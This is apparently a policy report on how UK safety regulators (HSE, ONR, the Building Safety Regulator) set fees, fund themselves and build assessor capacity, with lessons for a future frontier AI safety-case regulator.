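ONR's accounts don't give its hourly rate, but they can be used to make a rough estimate. ONR's operating expenditure, excluding technical support and external research, was £97.2 million. If the 408 inspectors it had in 2024 each billed 1,332 hours, ONR would have to charge about £179 an hour to cover that expenditure. This is within the range of £150 to £200 assumed for the UK HPR1000 assessment.

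One extra specialist would cost the regulator much less than £218,300, because it already has an IT system and a finance team. A comparison between a new post and a contractor should therefore use a lower figure than the one the hourly rate is based on.

The regulator has to set its rate before it knows how many hours it will bill. With 60 specialists like the one in the table, it would cost £13.1 million to run and expect to bill 79,920 hours. If trainees replaced five specialists and billed almost nothing in their first year, income would fall by about £1.1 million while costs hardly changed. HSE blamed a similar mixture of turnover and inexperience for its COMAH deficit in 2024/25.

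### HSE's rates from April 2026

HSE raised its main hourly rates by about 3% on 1 April 2026. HSE (2026) lists the old and new figures, which include these:

| Regime | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | £322 | £332 |
| Wind and marine energy | £246 | £253 |
| Consents for work with ionising radiation | £227 | £234 |
| COMAH sites | £212 | £218 |
| Onshore oil, gas and geothermal wells | £204 | £210 |
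| Fee for intervention | £183 | £188 |
| Oil, gas and chemical pipelines | £173 | £178 |
| Explosives | £145 | £149 |

The offshore rate is 52% higher than the COMAH rate and 77% higher than the FFI rate. HSE calculates all three on a consistent basis, so the differences must come from what each regime costs and how many hours HSE can bill under it.

Some of the costs are specific to one industry. The offshore rate covers research on offshore hazards, guidance for operators and inspectors, and time spent talking to the industry about common problems, as well as salaries, offices and corporate services. HSE keeps these indirect costs separate, so a chemical company's fees don't pay for offshore research. A regime that bills relatively few hours has to recover more of its indirect costs from each hour.

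Travel also raises the hourly rates. When inspectors visit a platform, HSE bills the time from check-in for the outward journey until they land back onshore, and recovers the cost of their other travelling time through the hourly rate. COMAH operators also pay for travel through the rate, so the operator of a remote site pays no more per hour than the operator of a site near an HSE office.

Pay probably explains part of the gap too, since offshore specialists can earn high salaries in industry. HSE also uses some of its offshore oil and gas specialists to regulate wind farms, which may be why the wind farm rate is the second highest in the table. But HSE's charging guides don't give an amount for each type of cost, so they don't show how much of the £114 difference between the offshore and COMAH rates comes from pay.

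### What an operator pays for

At £332 an hour, the longest of HSE's published offshore assessments would cost about £369,000 and the shortest about £44,000. A typical inspection by three inspectors would cost about £74,000.

These sums are small for a large operator. The longest assessment was for a vessel that could process 30,000 barrels of oil a day. At an assumed $70 a barrel, a day's output at full capacity would sell for about £1.6 million, so HSE's fee equals less than six hours of sales. The operator has a much stronger reason to avoid delay than to reduce the hours HSE charges for.

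HSE charges for detailed discussion of a particular safety case before submission, but not for general advice it can give in a short phone call. For the vessel's operator, £332 an hour is a cheap way to avoid a delay, but a smaller company might put off the discussion to save money and then submit a worse case.

Offshore operators also pay for enforcement. HSE recovers the cost of serving a notice on an operator even if the operator appeals and wins, but it can't charge for responding to the appeal. Under COMAH, HSE doesn't charge for dealing with a disputed invoice or a formal challenge to a regulatory decision. Without these exemptions, a company that disputed a decision would have to pay HSE's costs as well as its own, so it might accept a decision it thought was wrong.

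If the COMAH authorities hire a contractor, the operator pays the actual cost, which appears separately on the invoice.

HSE keeps its inspectors out of billing. Its finance staff issue the offshore invoices each quarter, chase late payments and handle companies' queries. A group that includes industry representatives and HSE officials reviews how the offshore scheme works, and the National Audit Office examines the accounts. These arrangements mean that inspectors don't have to discuss a safety problem and an unpaid bill in the same meeting, but HSE still has an interest in having enough billable work.

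### Paying for regulation and paying for a breach

HSE charges every dutyholder in the offshore and COMAH regimes for the work it does on them, whether or not it finds anything wrong. Under FFI, by contrast, a business that complies with the law pays nothing. If an inspector finds a material breach, meaning one serious enough to notify the business about in writing, the business pays £188 an hour. HSE (2026) describes this as a charge for the time it takes to identify what is wrong and help put it right.

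Both charges can apply at a lower-tier COMAH site, even though it doesn't have to submit a safety report. Suppose HSE spends 20 hours checking how a lower-tier warehouse stores flammable solvents. The operator pays £4,360 at the COMAH rate even if the storage is faultless. The inspector also finds an unguarded packing machine, unrelated to the solvents. If HSE spends six hours on that breach, the operator pays another £1,128 under FFI, which it would not have owed if the machine had been guarded.

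At most upper-tier sites, HSE charges the COMAH rate for all its health and safety work, including work on machine guards. The exceptions are sites where the dangerous substances are only ancillary to the main business. At that rate, the same six hours would cost £1,308, whether or not there was a breach. HSE can't charge for the same work under both COMAH and FFI, and FFI doesn't apply at licensed nuclear sites.

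FFI is a poor way to pay for safety case regulation because it charges operators only for breaches. An inspector may usefully spend a week testing whether an operator's controls would prevent an explosion, but if they would, the regulator recovers nothing for that work.

HSE's *Consultation on Proposed Changes to Cost Recovery* (2024) explains that FFI doesn't support a programme of planned, risk-based inspections, because it brings in money only when an inspector finds a material breach. HSE gave this as a reason for extending full cost recovery to pipelines, onshore wells, wind and marine energy, and explosives. FFI would stop applying wherever HSE introduced full cost recovery.

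The consultation drew 38 responses. Eleven opposed the change for wind and marine energy, and the same number supported it or were neutral. Some companies feared that HSE would start to pursue revenue, or would target businesses that paid quickly and argued less. HSE answered that it would choose inspections using risk-based plans, and that charging had not damaged its relationships in other regimes. HSE has relevant experience, but it was defending its own proposal and gave no data on those relationships or on how it had chosen inspections.

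Explosives companies complained that HSE was very slow to process applications, and that they couldn't see how higher charges would improve the service. HSE accepted that it had lacked adequate resources and said it had recently recruited two officers to concentrate on permissions. A regulator can raise its fees quickly, but the service won't get faster until it has recruited and trained the staff.

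### Fee for intervention since 2012

HSE introduced FFI in October 2012 to move some of the cost of regulation from taxpayers to businesses that break the law. For several years the scheme cost more to run than it brought in. British Safety Council's *HSE increases Fee For Intervention (FFI) charges by almost 20 per cent* reports that HSE lost £1.9 million on FFI in the year before April 2019, when it raised the rate from £129 to £154 an hour. HSE blamed the deficits and inflation for the increase. The current rate is 46% above the old £129 rate.

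The main objection to FFI has always been about incentives. An inspector who notices a minor fault can mention it informally at no charge to the business, or decide it is a material breach and earn HSE a fee. Inspectors receive no share of the money, but their managers have budgets to meet. A business that expects a bill may also be less willing to ask HSE for help or show an inspector something that worries it.

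Two reviews in 2014 came to different conclusions. In January Martin Temple, who chaired the manufacturers' organisation EEF, published a general review of HSE for the government. He was concerned that FFI linked HSE's income to its enforcement decisions and damaged its reputation for impartiality. He recommended phasing the scheme out unless HSE could break that link or show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

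Later that year, an independent panel led by Professor Alan Harding reviewed FFI. It concluded that the scheme was achieving its purpose, found no evidence that it had influenced enforcement decisions, and saw no workable alternative. The government kept FFI. Temple had objected partly because the incentive could damage trust in HSE, so the panel's finding about enforcement decisions did not fully answer his objection.

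The next problem was how HSE handled disputes. OCS, a cleaning and services company, contested a bill of just over £2,000 for an alleged breach concerning workers' exposure to vibration. The panel that decided such disputes had two members from HSE and one from outside. OCS argued that this made HSE the judge of its own case, and in 2016 the High Court allowed it to bring a judicial review, a legal challenge to how a public body makes decisions.

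HSE settled the case in 2017 before a full hearing. Since September of that year, a panel independent of HSE has decided disputes that HSE and the business cannot resolve. A lawyer chairs it, and the other two members have practical experience of health and safety. A business that loses has to pay for the time HSE spent on the dispute, so contesting a small bill may not be worthwhile.

There is little evidence on whether FFI distorts inspection. The deficits show that HSE was not making a profit, but they don't rule out distortion, because every extra billed hour still brought in money. A regulator with a deficit may feel more pressure to find breaches than one that covers its costs. The Harding panel's finding is more direct evidence, though it came less than two years after FFI began.

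Local councils could provide a better test, because they inspect many shops, offices and warehouses but don't charge FFI. A researcher could compare how often HSE and councils reported breaches in writing at similar premises before and after October 2012. If only HSE's rate jumped, that would suggest the fee had changed inspectors' behaviour, although HSE might instead have become better at choosing dangerous sites.

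If a safety case regulator's income depended on proven breaches, that could affect its choice of work as well as its verdicts. A missing machine guard takes an hour to find and is hard to dispute, whereas a weak assumption in an explosion model may take weeks to find, and the operator's consultants will probably contest it. The regulator would therefore have a reason to look for missing guards rather than check the model's assumptions.

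### ONR's income in 2025/26

FFI doesn't apply to ONR's licensed sites. ONR charges the nuclear industry for its work, and in 2025/26 the industry paid £98.5 million, or 93% of ONR's total income of £105.5 million. Government grants provided £4.6 million. The remaining £2.4 million came from other sources, including £0.8 million from the energy department for work on advanced nuclear technologies.

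ONR also breaks down the fees it charged by activity:

| Activity | Fee income |
|---|---|
| Licensing of nuclear installations | £58.0 million |
| Generic design assessment | £18.1 million |
| Civil nuclear security | £14.2 million |
| Safeguards | £7.1 million |
| Transport of radioactive materials | £1.1 million |
| Advanced nuclear technologies | £0.8 million |

ONR isn't allowed to charge industry for fire safety or for some of its transport work, so a grant pays for these. ONR expects this grant to cover about 4.65% of its budget in 2026/27. ONR also doesn't pass on some smaller costs. For example, the government had paid for an asset that ONR uses in its safeguards work, so ONR didn't charge for the yearly cost of writing it down and recorded a deficit of £155,000.

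Besides charging for inspectors' time, ONR passes on the cost of technical support contracts, research and security vetting directly to the company that needs them. If ONR hires an outside expert to examine a reactor design, for example, the designer pays.

ONR can charge only for what it spends and can't build up reserves. At the end of March 2026 it had £7.8 million in cash, enough for about 27 days of spending. It has used government loans to pay for investment and repaid £1.7 million of them during the year. A regulator that needs 18 months to replace an inspector ought to recruit specialists a year before the work arrives, but ONR would find that hard without reserves.

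### Recommendation 44

Fingleton addressed ONR's charges in recommendation 44 of his review, writing that the present model causes substantial overheads and inefficiencies. ONR charges the same rate for every inspector, whatever their experience. Its monthly charges vary, which makes it hard for companies, especially small ones, to predict their annual costs. ONR also can't keep a surplus to reinvest in research, international work or its own skills.

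He recommended that ONR charge rates that reflect inspectors' experience, fix prices where possible, explain costs more clearly, and be allowed to make a surplus and reinvest it. He also wanted a larger government grant for international work. The target was to revise the model by September 2026 and begin the new charges in March 2027.

The UK government agreed in March 2026 that the model was inflexible and created uncertainty for both ONR and industry. It plans to base fees more closely on inspectors' expertise and the complexity of each case. ONR will be able to keep surpluses within "guardrails", which the government has yet to agree with the sector. The government also expects the reform to reduce ONR's need to borrow for day-to-day costs.

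These changes require amending several pieces of legislation, and the government will make them only alongside a programme to change ONR's culture. In the meantime, ONR is supposed to improve its administration and make its charges more transparent. By July 2026 it had given its board a paper on the options and begun a wider review of its funding.

ONR was less critical of the model than the government was. It said in its annual report that the risk of having too little money for future investment had fallen during the year, because the current arrangements allowed suitable investment and gave it access to loans. Both views can be right, since ONR can have enough money while dutyholders struggle to predict their bills. ONR's total spending in 2025/26 was only 6% below budget, but a single company's bill can vary far more when it submits a new safety case or has an accident.

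Charging higher rates for more experienced inspectors would reduce the extra amount a company pays when ONR sends a beginner. Suppose an expert can assess a submission in 50 hours and a newly qualified inspector needs 100. At a uniform rate of £180 an hour, the company pays £9,000 for the expert and £18,000 for the beginner. If the rates were £240 for the expert and £140 for the beginner, it would pay £12,000 or £14,000, and the difference would fall from £9,000 to £2,000. However, the company might press for cheaper inspectors on work that needed an expert, so ONR would have to keep control of who does what.

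Some explosives companies asked HSE for a similar change, with separate rates for administrative and specialist staff. HSE still charges one rate under each of its main hourly regimes. A single rate is easier to administer and avoids arguments about whether a task needed a senior inspector.

Fixed prices would be more difficult. If ONR quoted £500,000 for an assessment and the safety case turned out to be poor, it would have to cover the cost of the extra hours itself or stop asking questions. If it raised its prices to cover that risk, operators with good cases would subsidise those with bad ones. ONR could offer a fixed price for a defined first stage, where the work is easier to estimate, and charge by the hour for dealing with any problems found during it.

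Letting ONR keep a surplus would help it recruit early and cope with a quiet year, but would weaken the rule that it can't gain from overcharging. A cap on reserves could limit that gain, with any excess going back to the companies that paid it. A cap of 5% of yearly spending would allow about £5.3 million, or 18 days' costs. That could pay about 24 specialists like the one in the worked example for a year, but it would not cover a long fall in income.

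### Levies and mixed fees

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, relies mainly on levies. Each operator pays a safety case levy that depends on the type of facility, so operators pay more for a large production platform than for a simple installation. The amount doesn't rise when NOPSEMA asks more questions about the safety case. NOPSEMA can charge a separate levy towards the cost of investigating a serious accident.

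US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities that taxpayers fund, from applicants and licence holders. It charges by the hour for work on a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. Licence holders also pay an annual fee towards work that benefits them as a group, such as research and writing rules. Small businesses can pay a reduced annual fee.

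An example shows how much the choice matters to a small operator. Suppose a regulator oversees ten operators and costs £10 million a year, including £4 million for shared work such as research and guidance. The smallest operator has 3% of the industry's capacity. It takes up 2% of the regulator's chargeable hours in a quiet year, but 10% in a year when it submits a new safety case.

| How the regulator charges | Small operator's bill in a quiet year | Bill in a year with a new safety case |
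|---|---|---|
| Everything by the hour | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Equal levy on each operator | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Levy by capacity | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Shared work by capacity, the rest by the hour | £240,000 | £720,000 |

Levies are the most predictable charge for companies and give the regulator a steady income. Hourly billing makes both the companies' bills and the regulator's income uncertain, although the regulator can help companies by giving estimates and warning them before it exceeds those estimates. Under the mixed system, the regulator can count on £4 million however many submissions it receives.

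A levy can still rise sharply if the number of payers falls. When a power station closes, the others must cover its share of the fixed costs unless the regulator can cut its spending. This was a concern in the American nuclear industry as reactors closed, and in 2019 Congress limited the annual fees that operating reactors pay. The limit protects the remaining operators, but it makes it harder for the NRC to keep staff who temporarily have no work.

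Hourly billing gives a company some reason to submit a clear, complete safety case, because a poor one costs more to assess. The effect is probably weak for large operators, for whom delay is much more expensive than the fee. Hourly billing also gives the regulator a reason to keep asking questions, because it can bill for the extra time. Fingleton argued that local authorities and their consultants can similarly prolong disagreements when someone else pays for their time, though he did not apply the argument to ONR.

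A levy removes that temptation, but it may tempt a manager with a tight budget to cut an assessment short, because the regulator receives the same amount however thorough the work is. Companies also have less reason to improve a bad submission. The regulator can refuse to start work on a safety case that fails to meet basic standards, which delays the company even if it doesn't change the fee.

How fairly a charge treats small firms depends more on its formula than on whether it is a levy. The small operator in the example does badly under an equal levy and well under one based on capacity. But capacity is a poor measure of the regulator's work, since a small plant with a new technology can take longer to assess than a large conventional one. Hourly billing follows that work more closely, so it falls hardest on a new company with a novel design and no revenue.

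American law deals with that problem partly by setting a lower hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants, which leaves out some of the NRC's overheads, so others have to pay the difference. A British regulator could give small firms a similar discount, but because fees must cover costs, it would need a grant or have to charge everyone else more.

Of these options, a mixed system seems best for a regulator that receives few submissions at irregular intervals. A levy could pay for the permanent specialists it needs even in a quiet year, and hourly fees could pay for the extra work when a safety case arrives. The hourly fees should be high enough to make a bad submission expensive for the operator, but the regulator should not have to rely on them to pay its permanent staff.

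### Does industry funding threaten independence?

A regulator that depends on industry for its funding could become too lenient. But an operator has to pay for ONR's questions even if it dislikes them, whereas an auditor or consultant can lose a client by giving an unwelcome answer.

ONR gets 93% of its income from industry, yet the main complaint about it is excessive caution, which suggests that industry money doesn't necessarily make a regulator lenient. However, billing by the hour could give a regulator a financial reason to be too cautious. Fingleton blamed other causes for ONR's caution, and the available figures can't separate their effects from that of hourly billing.

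Dependence on fees is a greater risk where companies can choose whether to use the regulator. Generic design assessment is voluntary and brings in 17% of ONR's income. If designers avoided it because they thought it too demanding, ONR would lose work and might have to cut staff. The government expects designers to go through the process, which limits this risk.

A regulator depends more on each payer when it has few of them, and a frontier AI regulator would probably have only a handful. If one company provided half of the regulator's income, its closure could put half the staff at risk, and everyone involved in a decision to refuse it permission would know that. Reserves would help because the regulator could refuse permission without having to make redundancies a few months later.

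Taxpayer funding would remove the direct link with industry but leave the regulator dependent on ministers, who could cut its budget to save money or because its decisions were unpopular. Fingleton notes that ONR's grants are small and take considerable work to secure through government spending reviews. In August 2026 sponsorship of ONR was due to move from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department, which also wants new nuclear power stations. The change is administrative and doesn't give the energy department control over ONR's safety decisions, but replacing industry's money with that department's grants would not obviously make ONR more independent.

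The more useful protections concern who controls the money. Parliament could set the charging formula in law, so that neither a company nor a minister could reduce the regulator's income in response to a particular decision. The regulator could keep billing separate from assessment, as HSE does, and let an independent panel decide disputes about fees. Industry should be able to see and challenge the regulator's costs but have no say in how many hours the regulator spends on a safety case it finds unconvincing.

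## Coping with the first wave of submissions

A new regulator has to hire most of its assessors before it has collected many fees. Their workload is heaviest at the start because every existing operator must submit a safety case by the same deadline. Companies don't yet know how much detail the regulator wants, and assessors haven't agreed on what is good enough. The regulator is still recruiting, so its few experienced staff have to train newcomers while assessing the hardest cases.

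These problems make each other worse. A recruit who is unsure of the standard asks more questions, and a poor submission takes up time that a senior assessor could have spent writing guidance to prevent the next one.

The workload falls after the first wave. HSE received about 215 offshore safety cases within six months in its first wave. In June 1995 it expected 15 to 20 cases a year for installations that were new or entering British waters for the first time, and 60 revised cases a year from 1997, according to Hansard (1995).

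### The offshore launch

HSE started hiring early but filled its posts slowly. It first advertised for offshore specialists in March 1991, 32 months before operators had to submit their safety cases, and 533 people applied (Hansard, 1991). By January 1992 it had made 39 formal offers, but only 19 of those people had started work, and 40 of the 122 inspector posts planned for that April were empty (Hansard).

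The government promised to raise the offshore safety budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, aimed to have about 400 staff by April 1994. The division nearly met that target, according to his figures and Hansard (1996).

| Date | Staff in the offshore division | Stage of the launch |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | about 100 | HSE takes over offshore safety |
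| April 1992 | 226 | HSE consults on draft regulations |
| April 1993 | 320 | Regulations take effect the next month |
| April 1994 | 375 | Assessment is under way |
| April 1995 | 343 | Eight months remain |
| March 1996 | 309 | The first wave is over |

The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November to submit their cases, and HSE then had two years to assess them. The installations could keep running in the meantime. Six projects had already volunteered for trials, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), and one operator submitted its trial case in January 1992.

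Most companies still submitted their safety cases close to the deadline. About ten weeks before it, *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (Knott, 1993) reported that HSE had received fewer than a quarter of the cases. Only one case missed the deadline, by a day, because it was delayed on its way from Norway.

HSE chose 64 "exemplars" to assess first, so that every company got early experience of the process, according to Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, a 1994 article from inside HSE. Each company then had to apply the lessons to its other cases before HSE examined them in detail. Shell had 29 cases to prepare, so correcting a common fault after the first one could save much repeated work.

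Even so, the start was inefficient. Hudson acknowledged that HSE was "overassessing" and that assessors sometimes duplicated each other's work. Assessors also raised many queries in formal notes, which created a lot of paperwork and some confusion. HSE told them to discuss problems with the company first and send a note only if that failed.

HSE had planned to complete 118 assessments by the end of March 1995 but had accepted only 89 cases by then, according to its *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Two months later the total was 102. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that HSE had accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November. HSE must therefore have accepted at least 123 in the last six months, or about 20 a month, compared with about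 six a month over the previous year and a half.

This late rush might mean that assessors became less demanding as the deadline approached. It may also have a more innocent explanation, since Hudson had reported a year earlier that many cases were waiting only for answers on one or two technical topics. The published figures can't show which explanation is right. HSE didn't refuse any of the cases, but it accepted many only after the operator had committed to a major programme of improvements.

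HSE accepted at least one safety case on the basis of a false description, which came to light only afterwards. The operator had claimed credit for explosion relief shown on the original drawings, although later modifications and new equipment had cast doubt on it.

HSE estimated that the industry spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations up to the end of 1995, including improvements to installations. The regulator's own costs were far smaller. Two years at £35 million a year would come to £70 million, or about £310,000 per accepted case. That overstates the cost of assessing a case, because the division also inspected installations and wrote new rules.

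### The Building Safety Regulator

Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) in 2022 in response to the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a London block of flats. BSR was originally part of HSE. In October 2023 it took over building control for all higher-risk buildings in England, roughly those at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall. At a stage called gateway 2, a developer must get BSR's approval before starting work.

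A regulator assessing a gateway 2 application faces a similar problem to one assessing an oil company's safety case, though the two are different kinds of document. Specialists in structures, fire safety and building control have to judge whether the application shows that the finished building will comply with the rules. Building work can't begin until they have decided.

The law allows 12 weeks for a decision on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. In August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and BSR approved only 39% of the applications it decided, according to Housing Today's *But regulator still doesn't meet statutory requirement as caseload grows* (2026). In November 2025, decisions on external remediation, which includes replacing dangerous cladding, took 44 weeks and the approval rate was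 32%.

Before its launch, BSR worked with councils, fire services and a forum of "early adopters" from industry to develop its procedures, according to its evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. But it faced a steadier and much larger flow of work than the offshore division had. In the 12 weeks to 28 June 2026, it received 705 gateway 2 applications, a rate of more than 3,000 a year. Nearly three-quarters were for work inside existing buildings.

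The Building Safety Regulator also borrowed most of its specialists. By its own figures, 493 people from outside organisations had worked on building control applications, compared with 152 of its own staff (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

| People who worked on applications | Number |
|---|---|
| BSR's regulatory leads and principal leads | 106 |
| BSR's case officers and their managers | 46 |
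| Outside building inspectors | 222 |
| Outside structural engineers | 125 |
| Outside fire service professionals | 108 |
| Other outside specialists | 38 |

Outsiders therefore made up 76% of the total. Some of BSR's own regulatory leads may be qualified inspectors or engineers, but BSR lists no internal posts for those disciplines. The number of outsiders working on applications each week ranged from 206 to 275, so BSR couldn't count on a fixed amount of their time.

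In its December 2025 report on BSR, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of building safety but called the delays "unacceptable" (Specification Online, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee*, 2025). Residents were waiting longer for the removal of dangerous cladding, leaseholders faced higher costs, and the government risked missing its target of 1.5 million new homes. The committee also found that an ageing workforce of building inspectors was struggling to meet demand. According to Building, a trade magazine, the committee recommended hiring more inspectors and simplifying approvals.

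### Whether the remedies worked

The government had already announced reforms in June 2025, including new leaders, a fast track for new buildings and a plan to take BSR out of HSE (Simmons & Simmons' *Inquiry*, 2025). That August, BSR set up an Innovation Unit to handle applications for new buildings. The unit puts specialists, many of whom still come from outside organisations, in a single team with BSR's own staff.

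Approvals for new buildings have since become much faster. The latest figures in the table come from Housing Today and FIS (2026), a trade body for companies that fit out building interiors.

| Type of work | Median approval time in August 2025 | Median approval time in August 2026 | Approval rate in 2025 | Approval rate in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 43 weeks | 22 weeks | 39% | 92% |
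| External remediation | 43 weeks | 33 weeks | 32% | 85% |
| Internal refurbishment | no comparable figure | 32 weeks | no comparable figure | 77% |

None of these times is close to the legal limit. The approval rates also leave out applications that BSR rejected as invalid, usually because they lacked basic information, and those withdrawn by applicants. In the 12 weeks to 28 June 2026, BSR decided 237 applications for internal work and approved 73% of them, or about 173. Another 299 were invalid or withdrawn, so only about a third of all applications closed in that period were approved.

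BSR also began "batching", sending groups of applications to outside suppliers for assessment. International Fire and Safety Journal's *BSR gateway 2 approvals rise to 71%* (2026) reports that the suppliers typically returned a full assessment in four weeks. But by spring 2026, BSR had sent out 758 refurbishment applications, received 321 back and decided only 82 of those, according to Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026). Batching seems to have sped up the specialists' reading but left a queue at the next stage, where BSR's staff have to decide or the applicant has to answer questions.

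On 27 January 2026 BSR left HSE and became a separate body under the housing ministry (Edwin Coe's *The Government's Annual Report 2026*, 2026). There is little sign so far that the move sped up approvals. The Innovation Unit's median approval time was already 22 weeks in the period to 29 March, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data March 2026* (2026), and the median for new buildings was still 22 weeks in August. The move may have helped in other ways, such as by making hiring easier, but the unit that halved the wait began work while BSR was still part of HSE. HSE had also run the offshore launch, so being part of HSE can't by itself explain the delays.

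Demand is also rising again. BSR had 138 open applications for new buildings in late June and 183 in a later update. That update describes a surge of applications linked to the Building Safety Levy, a new charge on housing developments.

### What caused the delays

Poor applications explain much of the trouble with internal refurbishment, where 56% of the applications that left the system between April and June 2026 were invalid or withdrawn. The roofing trade body NFRC (2026) reports that BSR has repeatedly blamed missing information about the design, the fire strategy and the control of construction. Many refurbishment applicants probably apply only once, so they can't learn from a first attempt as the oil companies did.

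But poor applications explain slow approvals less well. Remediation applications had the longest median approval time of the main types, at 35 weeks, even though they had the lowest share of invalid or withdrawn applications, at 12% of those that left the system. Some had probably needed corrections before approval, and BSR was also clearing old cases.

Unclear guidance probably caused some of the poor applications. On 22 June 2026, more than two and a half years after taking over building control, BSR published new guidance on how much detail a remediation application needs and what applicants commonly leave out. The approval rate for new buildings more than doubled in a year. This is more likely because developers learned what to submit, or because BSR started helping them fix problems that would previously have led to rejection, than because developers became twice as good at designing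 safe buildings. BSR also now tracks complex cases separately, which may account for part of the rise.

The best-supported explanation for the delays is that BSR had too few assessors it could direct itself. If outside specialists can complete an assessment in about four weeks, applications that took 43 weeks must have spent most of that time waiting for someone to start work, make a decision or reply. The wait fell most for new buildings, where BSR first put the specialists and its own staff in one team. New buildings also got new managers and political attention, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the team.

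It's harder to separate the effect of having too few assessors from the effect of borrowing them. The Lords found that the workforce was ageing, which suggests that there were too few inspectors nationally. If so, BSR could not have solved the problem just by offering permanent jobs. But borrowing made the shortage harder to manage, because the inspectors' employers had other work for them.

In the offshore launch, more than half of the safety cases were still waiting for HSE's acceptance 18 months after the submission deadline. That is longer than the 43-week wait that caused such complaints about BSR. Offshore operators lost far less from the delay because the law let them keep producing oil and gas, but their workers spent up to two years on installations whose safety cases HSE had not yet accepted.

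### Signs that a regulator is running out of capacity

A regulator can estimate the most applications it should have open at once by multiplying the number that arrive each week by the number of weeks allowed for each. BSR received about 59 a week from April to June 2026. If it took 12 weeks over each, it would have about 705 open at any time, but it had 1,505. To remove the excess in a year, BSR would have to close about 74 applications a week, 22% more than the 61 it was closing.

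A backlog usually starts growing before delays become obvious. In the 12 weeks to the end of March 2026, BSR received 769 applications and closed 610, according to its January to March figures. A regulator may receive more applications than it closes in one period by chance, but if this happens several periods in a row, it needs more assessors, fewer applications or a quicker process.

The median approval time can mislead managers because it counts only finished cases. It can fall when assessors take the easy new applications first, and rise when they deal with old ones. In June 2026 BSR still had 14 remediation applications from 2024, all at least 77 weeks old. A regulator should therefore track the age of its oldest open cases as well as the median.

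It should also record which discipline each case is waiting for. The offshore cases that stalled on one or two topics would have looked almost complete in a report on overall progress. A similar record for BSR's batches would show whether the returned assessments were waiting for a regulatory lead or for the applicant.

Another warning sign may be a drop in site visits, which the assessment figures won't show. HSE made the first wave of safety cases its offshore division's highest priority. A regulator in that position can meet its deadline by taking inspectors off site visits, but it will then learn less about what operators are doing.

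### Options for a new regime

Phased deadlines do the most to reduce the peak in demand for specialists. Suppose a regulator expects 30 safety cases, each needing 150 days of specialist work, and each specialist can spend 180 days a year on assessment. The regulator would need 50 specialists to finish all 30 cases in six months, but only 13 to finish them in two years. If every case then came back for an equally long review every five years, the reviews would need only five specialists, so a team of 50 would have very little to do after the first wave.

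Phasing leaves some operators without an assessment for longer. The regulator could take the most dangerous installations first, but it would then be judging the hardest cases when its staff had the least experience. HSE's exemplars were a reasonable compromise because they covered a range of installations and gave every company something to learn from. Trial cases submitted before the law takes effect can expose gaps in the guidance even earlier.

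The regulator also has to advertise its posts at least 18 months before the cases arrive, so that recruits can work independently by then. It should advertise earlier if it expects some candidates to turn down its offers. HSE began much earlier than that and still fell behind its assessment plan. Parliament can help by passing the law well before it takes effect, so that the regulator knows which disciplines it needs.

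Provisional acceptance lets an operator continue while it makes agreed improvements or waits for a full assessment. It suits activities already under way, where stopping everything at once would be very costly. It is less suitable for new activities, because the regulator gives up its best chance to prevent the risk. AI models released before a law took effect would be in a similar position to the existing platforms, while a new model would be more like a building whose construction hasn't started.

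Any provisional permission should have an expiry date and a list of promised improvements, and inspectors must have time to check those improvements. HSE's inspectors had to make such checks for years after 1995. By then some operators wanted to replace promised measures with cheaper alternatives, so the inspectors also had to assess new technical arguments.

The regulator would have to pay for all of this before it collected any fees. At the £218,300 a year each used earlier to work out an hourly rate, 13 specialists would cost about £2.8 million in their first year, when they would mostly be training. If the regulator borrowed that sum and recovered it only from the first 30 safety cases, it would have to add about £85 to its normal hourly rate of £164. Companies that joined the industry later would benefit from the trained staff without having paid to train them. A government grant, or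 a loan that all operators repay through a levy over ten years, would spread the cost more fairly and let the regulator start hiring before it had anyone to charge.

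## Who could assess frontier AI safety cases today

No public body in Britain, the European Union or the United States yet approves safety cases for frontier AI models before release. Several public bodies test these models or enforce rules on their developers, and a new regulator would probably recruit some of its first assessors from those bodies.

### What the proposals say about reviewers

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a reviewer would ideally have expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, enough time to examine cases in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model itself. They warned decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases until the reviewer has built enough capacity. Their main evidence, which included the Nimrod Review, came from other industries, where weak review let errors and confirmation bias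 through. They thought the problem could be worse for AI because the technology is new and complex and reviews may depend more on personal judgement.

A reviewer can't build that capacity without cases to practise on. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggested a provisional body that would start by giving only advice and feedback and gain the power to decide later. HSE's trial offshore cases gave its assessors similar practice. While the provisional body was only advisory, though, a developer could ignore its advice and release the model anyway.

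*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and adding more specific rules over time. Principles are more adaptable than rules but cost more to enforce, so the paper also tells governments to "urgently build up regulatory capacity". It assumes that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The second assumption is plausible only if the regulator has at least a few specialists in each subject, since an official who knows too little to write a rule may also know too little to spot a bad argument.

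Neither paper estimates how many staff a regulator would need, but *Certified Safe* (2024) offers comparisons. The certification service of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The paper models its proposal on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model, and would have to meet an agreed list of requirements before deploying it.

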